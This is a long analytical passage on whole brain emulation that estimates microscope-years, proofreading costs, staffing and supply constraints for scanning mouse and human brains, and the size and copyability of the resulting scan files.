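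Hanson also argued that being good at making emulations does not make a firm better at making cheaper ones, since rivals can invest in research too. Shulman answered that only the leader could spend its money on running emulated researchers, while rivals would have to hire people. Miller added that a promising rival could borrow money. Shulman expected governments to seize the technology, and thought lenders who feared this would hold back.

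Shulman's scenario also depends on who is scanned. He imagined a group choosing a few able people with shared convictions as templates, making millions of copies, and regularly resetting them to earlier saved versions to keep their aims from drifting. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that firms seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power. Neither had evidence about how copies of one person would behave.

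A rival with no scans could not image its first brain within the one year Hanson gave, even with the roadmap's thousand microscopes. It could catch up in that time only by obtaining a copy of the leader's scan file. A rival that already had its own scans would need only the software, which Hanson expected to leak.

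## Mapping a mouse brain: what current microscopes can do

Nobody has built the thousand-microscope centre that Sandberg and Bostrom imagined, so the best evidence about scanning speed comes from smaller brains. The most useful is the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres of tissue and is the largest for which anyone has drawn up a serious budget for a full connectome.

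### From tissue to wiring diagram

After fixing the brain and removing it from the skull, technicians stain it with osmium or another heavy metal so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. Chemicals soak in slowly, so technicians have to cut even a small brain into pieces before staining it. Pieces about a millimetre thick have given reliable results. A diamond knife then cuts each piece into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick. According to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*, the Allen Institute cut its sample of mouse cortex into more than 25,000 layers. The sample was about a millimetre across, so each layer was roughly 40 nanometres thick.

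For expansion microscopy, technicians cut the fixed brain into sections of 50 to 70 micrometres, about a thousand times thicker than the slices used for electron microscopy, and swell them in a series of gels. Fluorescent dyes that stick to all kinds of proteins then reveal the outlines of the cells. One version of the procedure takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to the last image.

With either method, many tracing mistakes begin when software aligns each layer of images with the next. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a nerve fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each covers 20 nanometres of depth. The best alignment software leaves real misalignments in as few as 0.06% of neighbouring pairs. At that rate, the fibre would cross about 30 misaligned pairs, though only misalignments near the fibre could affect its tracing.

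After neural networks trace the neurons, people proofread the result. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, according to Schons. In the mouse, correcting only the nearby branches of one pyramidal cell takes about 40 hours. Pyramidal cells are large neurons in the cortex with long, thin, heavily branched output fibres.

As long as people correct tracing errors by hand, they will have to repeat this part of translation, called proofreading, for each new brain.

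### How to count scope-years

Zeiss built an electron microscope with 61 beams in 2015, and current models have 91, each scanning its own small patch of tissue. Together they can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts. But the machine is also stopped for sample changes and maintenance, so its average over round-the-clock operation is between 100 and 200 million voxels per second. This is at least a hundred times the speed of the single-beam microscope in the 2008 roadmap, but only a tenth to a fifth of the speed Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for.

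The averaged rate gives the number of scope-years:

scope-years = (tissue volume / voxel volume) / (voxels per second × seconds in a year)

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels if each is a cube 10 nanometres wide. At 200 million voxels per second, one microscope would take 2.5 billion seconds, or 79 years, to image them all. Twenty microscopes would take about four years, which matches the figure Zanichelli and colleagues give. At 100 million voxels per second, they would take about eight years.

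The estimate depends heavily on voxel size. Connectomics researchers usually ask for voxels between 10 and 20 nanometres wide, and a 20-nanometre cube has eight times the volume of a 10-nanometre one. At 20 nanometres, imaging a mouse brain would take about 10 scope-years. But if blurrier images led to more tracing errors, the work of finding and correcting them by hand could cancel out the time saved.

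### The Wellcome budget

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, published a plan for mapping the whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's summary of the plan, imaging would cost $200–300 million, take 20 microscopes running continuously for about five years, and produce about 500 petabytes of data. Human proofreading would cost a further $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

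These figures are projections. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, a five-hundredth of the total.

Twenty microscopes running for five years provide 100 scope-years, so each must image 5 cubic millimetres of tissue per year. That is an average of about 160 million voxels per second per microscope, which is within the range that today's machines can sustain. The table compares this with other estimates for the same job.

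| Basis of the estimate | Scope-years for one mouse brain |
|---|---|
| 91-beam microscope, 200 million voxels per second | 79 |
| Wellcome budget | 100 |
| 91-beam microscope, 100 million voxels per second | 158 |
| Allen Institute project, as Zanichelli and colleagues scale it up | 200–250 |
| Allen Institute project, scaled up in proportion to volume | 500 |

The last two rows come from a project that plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years with two 91-beam microscopes. A whole mouse brain has fifty times that volume, so imaging it in five years at the same pace would take 100 microscopes, though Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that it would take 40 to 50. The project's pace probably understates what the microscopes could do in a purpose-built centre, because the project has to develop its methods as it goes.

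The imaging budget looks plausible if the centre buys its own machines. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up and about as much again to maintain over three to five years, so 20 of the most expensive ones would cost around $400 million. Using existing facilities would cost much more, between $0.9 billion and $4.4 billion for 100 scope-years at the $1,000 to $5,000 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues quote. Owning many microscopes and keeping them busy therefore saves a lot of money. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* anticipates that only a handful of centres worldwide would image a whole mouse brain, while many more groups could share the later software stages.

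Proofreading makes up most of the cost. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne 2024) breaks down the Wellcome figures and adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. With these costs included, proofreading accounts for 86% to 95% of the total, slightly less than the "more than 95%" that Payne quotes.

Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years with current technology. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about three hours for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. A pyramidal cell needs 40 hours, so the estimate holds only if most neurons are much easier to correct. A smaller 2019 study by Motta and colleagues suggests that they might not be. Its team spent 4,000 hours on a piece of mouse cortex measuring 90 × 90 × 60 micrometres. At that rate the whole brain would take about 2 million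 person-years, twenty times Wellcome's figure. The software has improved since then, but the comparison shows how rough the labour estimate is. Estimates of the cost of proofreading range from "upwards of $1 billion", in Zanichelli and colleagues' report, to about $70 billion, if every neuron cost the $1,000 that Schons gives for rodents.

### What researchers have mapped so far

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years. Biologists traced its neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs and combined sections from several animals, so the map does not describe any single worm. Every later map in the table comes from one individual.

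| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Published | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, whole brain | 0.04 mm³ | about 140,000 | 2024 | complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 0.054 mm³ | about 166,000 | 2025 | complete |
| Mouse, visual cortex | 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 2025 | about 1,700 neurons |
| Human, temporal cortex | 1.05 mm³ | about 16,000 | 2024 | 104 neurons |

Researchers have also imaged the whole brains of several larval zebrafish, each with about 100,000 neurons, but in autumn 2025 they were still proofreading the reconstructions. In one project, a team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a living fish and then scanned the same fish's brain. They needed hundreds of attempts to get a usable fish. Schons estimates that such combined activity and scan data for zebrafish has cost more than $10 million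 since 2019, and expected the connectome to be finished in 2026.

The mouse sample came from the MICrONS consortium, which an American intelligence research agency set up in 2016. The team first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos. They then took more than a petabyte of images of the sliced tissue, in which software found 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the output fibres of about 1,700 neurons, and these fibres alone gave more than 500,000 verified connections.

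The human sample came from a patient's epilepsy surgery. Google ran its tracing software on thousands of its own AI chips, but expert reviewers still spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected. Researchers can look up part of the wiring in both cortex maps, but a model built from the uncorrected parts would contain many false connections, so neither map is a connectome in the sense that the fly maps are.

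The mouse cube also shows why methods that worked on flies do not transfer easily to mice. It has about eighteen times the volume of the male fly's nervous system but fewer neurons. The whole mouse brain averages about 7,000 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, compared with about 330 in the fly. A microscope must therefore image over twenty times as much tissue for every neuron, and each neuron's branches pass through many more images where the software can make tracing errors.

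### Replacing electron microscopes

Expansion microscopy could relieve the shortage of fast electron microscopes because it works with cheaper light microscopes. The most complete demonstration is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They swelled mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, so that an ordinary laboratory microscope could distinguish details 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth. They imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. With automatic tracing and manual corrections, they mapped the neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy studies.

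LICONN recorded 17 million voxels per second, less than a tenth of the best sustained rate for a 91-beam machine. Its voxels are about two and a half times larger, so the gap in tissue imaged per hour is smaller. At that speed, one microscope running without interruption would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, four to five times as long as a 91-beam machine at its best. A laboratory could close the gap by buying more of the cheaper microscopes, but it would also have to prepare and handle a large volume of gel, since a mouse brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill about two litres.

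Faster light microscopes exist, but they aren't sharp enough. One, ExA-SPIM, costs between $175,000 and $250,000 and records 946 million voxels per second. It has imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. With fourfold expansion, it can separate details 250 nanometres apart sideways and 750 in depth. With 16-fold expansion, the same lens would resolve about 62 and 188 nanometres, still three to four times coarser than LICONN. ExA-SPIM's developers are working on a sharper lens. Zanichelli and colleagues think that better optics combined with LICONN's tissue preparation could match the speed of electron microscopes, but nobody has demonstrated that combination across a whole brain.

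The fluorescent labels used with expansion also help with translation. Tavakoli and colleagues used them to tell excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones. They also located some of the direct electrical junctions between cells, which electron microscopes rarely reveal. Every extra label needs another colour channel or another round of staining, so a scan with 20 labels could take many times longer than a scan for shape alone. The team reduced this extra work by training software to predict some labels from the shape of the tissue.

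X-rays are a third possibility. They pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so the brain needs fewer cuts. Researchers have resolved single synapses this way in the laboratory, but the method needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and scientists compete for time on these machines. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) compares electron and expansion microscopy, and suggests that a mouse connectome may be feasible in the near future while a human one is further off.

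### Taking people out of proofreading

Cheaper microscopes would save little while proofreading costs billions. Making neurons easier to tell apart or improving the tracing software could reduce that cost.

The research nonprofit E11 Bio has developed the first, called PRISM. Researchers inject viruses carrying genes for 18 distinguishable proteins, and each neuron makes a random subset of them. Antibodies then stain the proteins in expanded tissue, and the combination of colours serves as a barcode for the cell. If a fibre disappears into a damaged patch, software can look for the same barcode on the other side, even if the gap is hundreds of micrometres wide. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour.

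Eighteen proteins give 2¹⁸ combinations, or 262,144, so about 270 neurons in a whole mouse brain would share each barcode on average. Neurons with the same barcode would be confused only where they ran close together. Delivering the genes is a bigger problem, because the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron and the proteins have to spread evenly into its furthest branches. One of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The animal must also receive the genes while alive, which would be much harder to arrange for a human subject.

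Payne, who works at E11 Bio, predicted in December 2024 that PRISM could produce a mouse connectome within five years at a hundredth of the current cost. He plans to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year. A whole mouse brain is 50,000 times the size of the hippocampus test, so reaching it would take a little under five such increases, which is consistent with his forecast. On that schedule, E11 Bio should be imaging about one cubic millimetre around the start of 2027. Payne made the forecast as part of an appeal for partners, and it assumes that the barcodes will solve most of the proofreading problem.

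Google Research took the other approach with PATHFINDER, released as a preprint in May 2025. It proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores how much each proposal looks like a real cell and rejects implausible shapes. Google reported 84 times the previous proofreading speed, or about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour.

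If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years instead of Wellcome's 100,000. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, proofreading would cost about $74 million. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading budget by 84 gives a similar figure of $83 million to $250 million. Imaging would then cost at least as much as proofreading in most versions of the budget, and the number of microscopes would matter far more than the number of proofreaders.

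PATHFINDER was tested on unusually good images, and nobody yet knows how well it would work on the damaged sections and uneven staining of a much larger scan. Zanichelli and colleagues would call its gain a step-change only if other groups can reproduce it on different data. A smaller improvement has already been seen on a newer sample of mouse hippocampus, where proofreaders worked five times faster than on the MICrONS data. That could reduce the cost of correcting one pyramidal cell from about $400 to $80.

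Storage would also become a larger share of the cost. Payne estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in a commercial cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Compression can probably remove most of that expense. One method shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without making the tracing worse, which would reduce Wellcome's 500 petabytes to about 4.

### The falling cost per neuron

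Over four decades, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The 2025 report bases these figures on its best estimates for the worm, fruit fly and zebrafish projects and on experts' estimates of current costs. The figures are adjusted for inflation and include every stage from preparing the tissue to proofreading. The launch post, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, attributes the fall to faster electron microscopes, automated tissue handling and better tracing software.

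The cost per neuron has fallen, but the series is a poor guide to the cost of mapping a mouse brain. It has very few points, each from a different animal, and the most recent comes from fish data that had not been fully proofread. Mouse neurons are also much bigger and more tangled. Schons puts proofreading in rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, ten times the total cost per neuron in small animals.

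A $1 billion mouse connectome would cost about $14 per neuron, which Schons rounds to $10. Imaging is already within that limit, at $3 or $4 per neuron in Wellcome's budget. Proofreading would have to cost about a hundredth of the price Schons gives. Costs fell 165-fold over 39 years, halving about every five years, and at that pace a further hundredfold reduction would take 35 years. Forecasts of a mouse connectome around 2030 therefore depend on costs falling much faster than they have, and automated proofreading is the main reason to expect that.

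Schons thinks researchers could map the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Elsewhere in his essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, including the microscopes, and each later one tens of millions. Payne gives similar figures for later connectomes, perhaps as low as $10 million.

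### Who is paying for the mouse

In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which committed $150 million to 11 projects over five years, less than 2% of even the lowest total in Wellcome's budget. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033.

Its largest synaptic mapping effort was a $33 million project, led by Harvard with Google and several other institutions, to reconstruct 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted its funding in early 2025, though Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work was apparently continuing without NIH money. The Allen Institute received about $6.1 million in the first year for its own project, which traces a loop connecting the cortex with deeper regions.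 According to the Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*, the team will also image an entire hemisphere at a resolution of 120 nanometres, then judge whether the method could handle a whole brain. This resolution is far too coarse to trace individual synapses, but each voxel has 1,728 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one, which makes it practical to image such a large region.

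Wellcome has since funded some of the work itself. Its *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) describes an award supporting a British group led by Jan Löwe, Gregory Jefferis and Anne Bertolotti that wants to obtain the structure of complete vertebrate and mammalian brains, including the mouse's.

John Ngai, who directs the NIH's brain research programme, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that the technology would need at least five more years before scientists could start on a whole mouse brain. Wellcome recommended a goal of 10 to 15 years, which from 2023 means completion between 2033 and 2038. That schedule includes several years of method development before the main scan. The scan would still take 100 microscope-years, so a centre with 20 microscopes could image a second mouse only about five years after the first.

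## How many human brains could be scanned in a year

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. The 20 microscopes in Wellcome's plan would take five years to image one mouse brain, so they would take about 12,000 years to image one human brain. Scanning human brains at any useful rate would require far more microscopes, or much faster ones.

The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates how many human brains could be scanned in a year. Its author posts as djbinder and has an Effective Altruism Forum profile that mentions a physics doctorate and a research job at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Claude, an AI model, helped with the calculations and wrote most of the appendices, which cover staff, laboratory space and manufacturing. The appendix figures are rough, as djbinder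 acknowledges, and some contain errors.

### Scope-years for one human brain

Each human figure in the table is the mouse figure multiplied by 2,400.

| Method | Scope-years, mouse | Scope-years, human | Largest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 79 | 190,000 | about 1 mm³ |
| Expansion microscopy as demonstrated | 370 | 900,000 | 0.001 mm³ |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 7 | 16,000 | none |

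The electron microscopy figure assumes voxels 10 nanometres wide and a speed of 200 million voxels per second, the most that today's machines can sustain. According to djbinder, 20 such microscopes "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain, but nobody has done this, and the four years is calculated from the microscopes' speed. At half the speed, a human brain would take 380,000 scope-years. djbinder thinks a resolution of about 15 nanometres is enough to pick out synapses, and with voxels of that width a human brain would take about 56,000 scope-years at full speed.

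The 2008 Oxford roadmap estimated that the same job would take only 3,500 scope-years, 54 times fewer. It assumed that microscopes would be five times faster than today's and that only a tenth of the tissue would need imaging at full resolution, which together account for almost the whole gap. If only a tenth does need full resolution, today's microscopes could image a human brain in about 19,000 scope-years.

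In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Logan Collins, Todd Huffman and Randal Koene independently scaled up three real systems and found that one microscope would need between 333,333 and 3.6 million years to image a human brain. The lowest figure is a projection for microscopes that researchers at Princeton rebuilt to steer the electron beam across nine image tiles before moving the sample. The Princeton team expected four of them, working 65% of the time, to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that pace, one microscope would take about 490,000 years to image a human brain, so the 333,333-year figure seems to assume that the microscopes never stop.

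Cutting the extremely thin slices that electron microscopes need is also a large job. One automated machine, GridTape, can collect more than 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area and 40 nanometres thick. At that rate, one machine would take about 20,500 years to slice a human brain. Wider slices would shorten this, and other machines have reliably cut slices three millimetres by three. The essay's total of 30 to 40 million slices per brain would require slices of at least 1,000 square millimetres, over a hundred times larger in area.

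Expansion microscopy is slower still at the speed of the LICONN trial on mouse cortex. The electron microscopy estimate allows for maintenance and sample changes, but the expansion microscopy estimate assumes that the microscopes never stop. If they ran 65% of the time, the total would be about 1.4 million microscope-years.

The estimate of 16,000 scope-years assumes that a microscope can combine LICONN's sharpness and tissue preparation with the speed of ExA-SPIM, which records data 56 times as fast as LICONN. This combination is still untested, but testing it would be fairly cheap. By the same arithmetic, seven such microscopes could image a mouse brain in a year, and seven ExA-SPIMs cost less than $2 million. Until someone does this, the estimate is better treated as a target than a forecast.

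The figure also covers only one pass over the tissue. A light microscope can record four to six fluorescent labels per pass, so 20 labels would take four or five passes, or 64,000 to 80,000 scope-years. Nobody knows how many labels an emulation needs, and Schons says it might be hundreds.

Different methods are even further from working. X-ray imaging has reached the necessary detail only in samples a few tens of micrometres across, and at its present speed, scanning a human brain would take millions of years. Another method would give every neuron a unique genetic barcode and read the connections with DNA sequencing, but this would require infecting all 86 billion neurons of a living person with a virus.

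### A plant for one brain a year

If imaging a brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, a plant with 16,000 microscopes could image one brain a year. In djbinder's plan, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, then expand and stain each block and load it onto a microscope.

Most of these steps are waiting for chemicals to act, so a technician spends about an hour and a half on each block, or two and a half hours with three or four rounds of staining. For the whole brain, this comes to 1.8 to 3.0 million hours. With supervision and quality control, the plant would need 1,000 to 2,000 full-time laboratory staff, or robots at a similar cost. That is several times the number of people who now work directly on brain emulation. Even with neighbouring fields included, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the workforce is probably below 5,000.

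The appendix overstates the volume of gel in the plant about a thousandfold. A one-millimetre block that swells 16-fold in each direction is 1.6 centimetres wide and has a volume of about 4 millilitres, but the appendix gives 16 centimetres and 4 litres. The 6,500 blocks undergoing chemical treatment at any one time would contain about 27 litres of gel, rather than 25 to 30 cubic metres, so the plant would need less wet-laboratory space than the plan suggests.

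The appendix also allows six and a half hours to image a block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of that volume. Even with the faster optics, a microscope would need about five days per block and would finish about 75 blocks a year. This mistake does not affect the figure of 16,000 microscopes, which comes from a separate calculation.

The thickness of the blocks is a harder problem, because the plan assumes that gels and stains will work through a block about 15 times as thick as the sections laboratories expand now. Thinner sections could hold the same volume if they were wider, but they would be more awkward to handle once swollen.

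The seams between blocks, already a concern in the 2008 roadmap, would total about 3.6 square metres. Nerve fibres would have to be matched across them in gels that may have stretched unevenly or torn, and there are no good public estimates of what this would cost.

Finishing the imaging in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, and in one month about 192,000, but djbinder estimates that the chemical steps would still take several weeks. The appendix's schedule for a single block comes to only four or five days, so the longer figure presumably includes other preparation. The chemical steps affect the date of the first scan much more than the number of scans per year, because once the plant is running, technicians can prepare the next brain while the microscopes are still imaging the previous one.

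The first human scan would also have to wait for rehearsals. Scanning destroys the brain, so a laboratory that later discovered it had left out an essential molecular label could not scan it again. djbinder therefore thinks that at least one complete mouse brain, and plausibly many, should be scanned first. In each rehearsal, 500 of the plant's microscopes could image the mouse brain in about five days, but preparing the tissue, building the emulation and comparing it with the animal's behaviour would take weeks or months.

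### What one scan would cost

Published estimates differ by a factor of 25 or more, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| djbinder, electron microscopy | about $100 billion | microscopes and their maintenance |
| djbinder, faster expansion microscopy | about $4 billion | 16,000 microscopes at current prices |
| djbinder, same microscopes | $0.8–1.6 billion | components only |
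| Schons, first human connectome | about $100 billion | the whole project, at current equipment prices |
| Schons, each later connectome | tens of billions | tissue processing, storage and computing |

The first row is a very rough estimate. Completing 190,000 microscope-years of imaging in five years would take 38,000 electron microscopes. Buying and maintaining them could cost $38 billion to $760 billion, depending on the price of each machine. Cheaper machines might do better than the fastest ones. The Princeton microscopes cost about $500,000 each and should image more tissue per month than the 61-beam machine that imaged the Harvard sample, which costs about $4 million.

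The $4 billion figure depends on the untested optics and counts only microscopes, at today's price for an ExA-SPIM. The lower figure, based on component costs, assumes that a factory could make the microscopes in bulk from parts costing $50,000 to $100,000.

Schons scales up from the mouse by a factor of a thousand, which is roughly the ratio of neurons. Imaging costs depend on volume, and scaling by volume would make his totals 2.4 times as large. His cost estimate for the first complete human emulation, tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, is lower than his estimate for the connectome it would require. He calls the emulation estimate optimistic and says the project could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. The connectome estimate assumes today's equipment prices, and equipment may be cheaper by the 2040s.

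Both authors assume that software will do almost all the proofreading. Reviewers spent three and a half hours per neuron on the Harvard sample, and at that rate a human brain would take 300 billion hours. If PATHFINDER's reported speed refers to a proofreader's time, using it would cut this to about 18 billion hours, or 9 million people working for a year. At $10 an hour that would cost about $180 billion, more than either author's estimate for the entire scan. The supply of proofreaders would then limit the number of templates, and building more microscopes would not help.

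Computing and storage would cost much less. A scan at 10 nanometres would produce about 10²¹ bytes of images. Compressed a hundredfold, these would cost about $2.4 billion a year to keep in a commercial cloud, or $100–500 million for the plant's own hardware. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, would take 30 to 3,000 years to trace the neurons automatically, depending on the method. (The appendix gives an upper limit of 300 years, but its figures for the slowest method work out to 3,000.) Renting 3,000 years of chip time would cost about $50 million.

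A chart in Schons's essay marks $1 billion and $10 billion as the prices at which a human connectome would become economically viable. Ten billion dollars is about 12 cents per neuron, while recent small-animal projects cost $100 per neuron. If costs keep falling at the rate they have since the 1980s, closing that gap would take about 50 years. For human scans to become affordable sooner, automated proofreading or cheap optics, and probably both, would have to lower costs faster than that.

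### Why the second brain costs less

The same microscopes can scan several brains, which lowers the average cost of each scan. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant scans one brain a year with 16,000 microscopes that cost $4 billion and last four years. Its 1,500 staff cost $100,000 each per year, and storing the images of each brain costs $300 million. The first brain costs $4.45 billion and the second $450 million, about a tenth as much. Over four years, the average is about $1.45 billion per brain. The example leaves out maintenance and chemicals, and the appendix has no figure for the chemicals.

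Scanning a second brain in the same year would require another 16,000 microscopes. But an organisation that had finished scanning one brain could then scan another with the same microscopes, for a small fraction of what a newcomer would have to pay. This would favour whoever built the first plant, provided that they kept the microscopes running.

The research needed to turn a scan into a model may also be largely a one-time cost. Researchers would have to learn how each type of neuron changes with experience. One way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, fix them after a set time and measure their molecules. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, by djbinder's estimate, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Most differences between people probably lie in the wiring, so the results should apply to everyone. If the rules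 also vary with a person's genes, each new template might need more experiments, which would reduce the savings on later brains.

### One, ten or a hundred templates a year

The number of brains that a group of microscopes can scan in a year is

brains per year = number of microscopes / scope-years per brain

The table applies this to each method. The costs and staff are for expansion microscopy with faster optics and one pass over the tissue.

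| Brains per year | Electron microscopes | Expansion, as demonstrated | Expansion, faster optics | Cost of the faster microscopes | Laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190,000 | 900,000 | 16,000 | $2.8–4 billion | 1,000–2,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 million | 9 million | 160,000 | $28–40 billion | 10,000–20,000 |
| 100 | 19 million | 90 million | 1.6 million | $280–400 billion | 100,000–200,000 |

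If the optics work, a government or a very big company could scan one brain a year, though it would be a large project. Scanning a hundred a year would take an entire industry. Mass production could lower the cost of the microscopes below the figures in the table, perhaps to $80–160 billion if they sold for the price of their parts.

Microscope manufacturers could not quickly equip even the smallest of these plants today. They make a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year worldwide, the two kinds most relevant here, according to djbinder. If they made 300 of the faster machines every year and each lasted five years, the world would have 1,500, enough to scan one brain every 11 years. They would have to expand production at least tenfold for the world to scan one brain a year.

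Extra labels would reduce any plant's output in proportion. The 160,000 microscopes that could scan ten people with one pass each would scan only two or two and a half if each brain needed 20 labels.

Templates accumulate because operators can keep the scan files. Scanning ten brains a year for 30 years would produce 300 templates, about the number of people in Hanson's scenario. A single plant scanning one brain a year would take 300 years to produce that many.

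### Who makes the microscopes

How much a few companies would control the supply of scanners depends on which scanning method is adopted. Zeiss makes the 91-beam electron microscopes in these estimates, so scanning people with them would mean ordering tens of thousands of complex machines from one manufacturer. Zeiss could influence who was able to scan, and so could the government of any country where it builds the microscopes.

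Some laboratories already avoid the most expensive machines by modifying microscopes from another manufacturer, JEOL. Two of the three systems in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* are of this kind. One team bought six second-hand for about $125,000 each and spent about as much again modifying each one. The second-hand market could hardly supply the hundreds of thousands needed for a human scan, but the example shows that one supplier's refusal to sell would not end a smaller project.

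Light microscopes would be harder for one company to control. An instrument like ExA-SPIM consists of a laser, optics that spread its light into a thin sheet, a camera and a stage that moves the sample. These instruments are simple to assemble, so djbinder expects the supply of parts to be the limit, particularly cameras, lasers and precision stages. The essay does not name the makers of these parts or give their market shares. All three have many other industrial uses, so a buyer could probably find alternatives, although an order for 16,000 of each might exceed what the usual suppliers could deliver.

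The lens may be the exception. The faster route needs one that is sharper than ExA-SPIM's and has a similarly wide field of view, and nobody sells one yet. The first company to make it could decide which laboratories received it until others copied the design. The lens would be a much narrower target for legal control than the microscopes as a whole.

### Preserved brains as a queue

A shortage of microscopes limits how many brains a laboratory can scan each year, but not how many it can store. If fixed tissue keeps its detail for years, laboratories could scan stored brains once microscopes were available. People who died before the first human emulation could then still become templates.

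The wait would be the number of brains ahead in the queue divided by the number scanned per year. With 1,000 stored brains, the last would wait 1,000 years at one scan a year, or ten years at 100 scans a year. If 50 people joined every year and the plant scanned only ten, the queue would grow by 40 a year, and each year's newcomers would wait four years longer than the previous year's.

Imaging a brain in 2030 with existing electron microscopes might cost $100 billion, but storing it until somebody has demonstrated faster optics might reduce the cost to a few billion. Storage also offers some protection against an irreversible mistake, since a laboratory could leave the tissue alone until researchers had learned from mice which labels matter.

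All this depends on how well preservation works, and the existing connectomes are weak evidence about that. The Harvard sample came from a living patient during surgery, but a brain fixed hours after death would already have begun to break down. An emulation that needed 20 molecular labels would also need those molecules to survive decades of storage, which is harder than keeping the wiring visible.

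A large store of brains would give the plant's owner more people to choose from without increasing the number of templates per year. With 1,000 brains in storage and ten scans a year, the owner could pick the ten that seemed most valuable and leave the others waiting indefinitely. The people in the queue could not object or take their brains elsewhere, so they would depend on the contracts they had signed and on someone still alive being willing to enforce them.

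## The scan file as a copyable asset, compared with the human genome race

A human scan may cost billions of dollars, but the result is a file, and a single leak can give someone else a copy. How long a scan stays scarce therefore depends on how easily its data spreads.

### The size of the file

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the size of the scan file at about 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. This assumes 100 bits for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, enough to record which neurons the synapse joins, its strength, its type and its position on the receiving neuron. The neurons' settings, such as the voltage at which each one fires, add about half a per cent to the file size.

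The time it takes to copy a file is

copying time = file size in bits / link speed in bits per second

Copying the 2-petabyte scan file over a link of 100 gigabits per second would take about 44 hours. At the essay's price of $20 per terabyte per month for cloud storage, keeping the copy would cost $40,000 a month. A thief with physical access could copy the file onto 67 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which would fit in the boot of a car.

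The raw images take up about 10²¹ bytes, half a million times as much as the scan file, and extra fluorescent labels would add more. The table uses the same link speed and storage price for each kind of data.

| Data | Size in petabytes | Time over one link | Cloud storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan file, 100 bits per synapse | 2 | 44 hours | $40,000 |
| Chemical concentrations at the roadmap's level 6 | 1,000 | 2.5 years | $20 million |
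| Raw images, compressed a hundredfold | 10,000 | 25 years | $200 million |
| Raw images, uncompressed | 1,000,000 | 2,500 years | $20 billion |

The second row shows how much the file size depends on the level of detail. It uses the 2008 roadmap's memory figure for level 6, which tracks chemicals inside each neuron. If the scan had to supply every concentration separately, the file would be 500 times larger than the essay's estimate and much harder to steal. Software could probably work out most of the values from fewer measurements, so this size is an upper limit for level 6.

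A large organisation could copy even the raw images if their owner cooperated. The transfer would take about nine days with hundredfold compression and a thousand links. But the recipient would need 10,000 petabytes of storage, and nobody could move that much data out of a building unnoticed.

### Why the images and tissue stay valuable

The scan file contains only what the software could extract from the images when the file was made. If the first version estimates each synapse's strength from its size, and neuroscientists later discover that shape matters too, whoever has the images can run better software on them to produce a better file. Everyone else would be left with the old version, because they would have no images to reprocess. Tracing all the neurons again would cost at most about $50 million by the essay's figures, little compared with the cost of a new scan.

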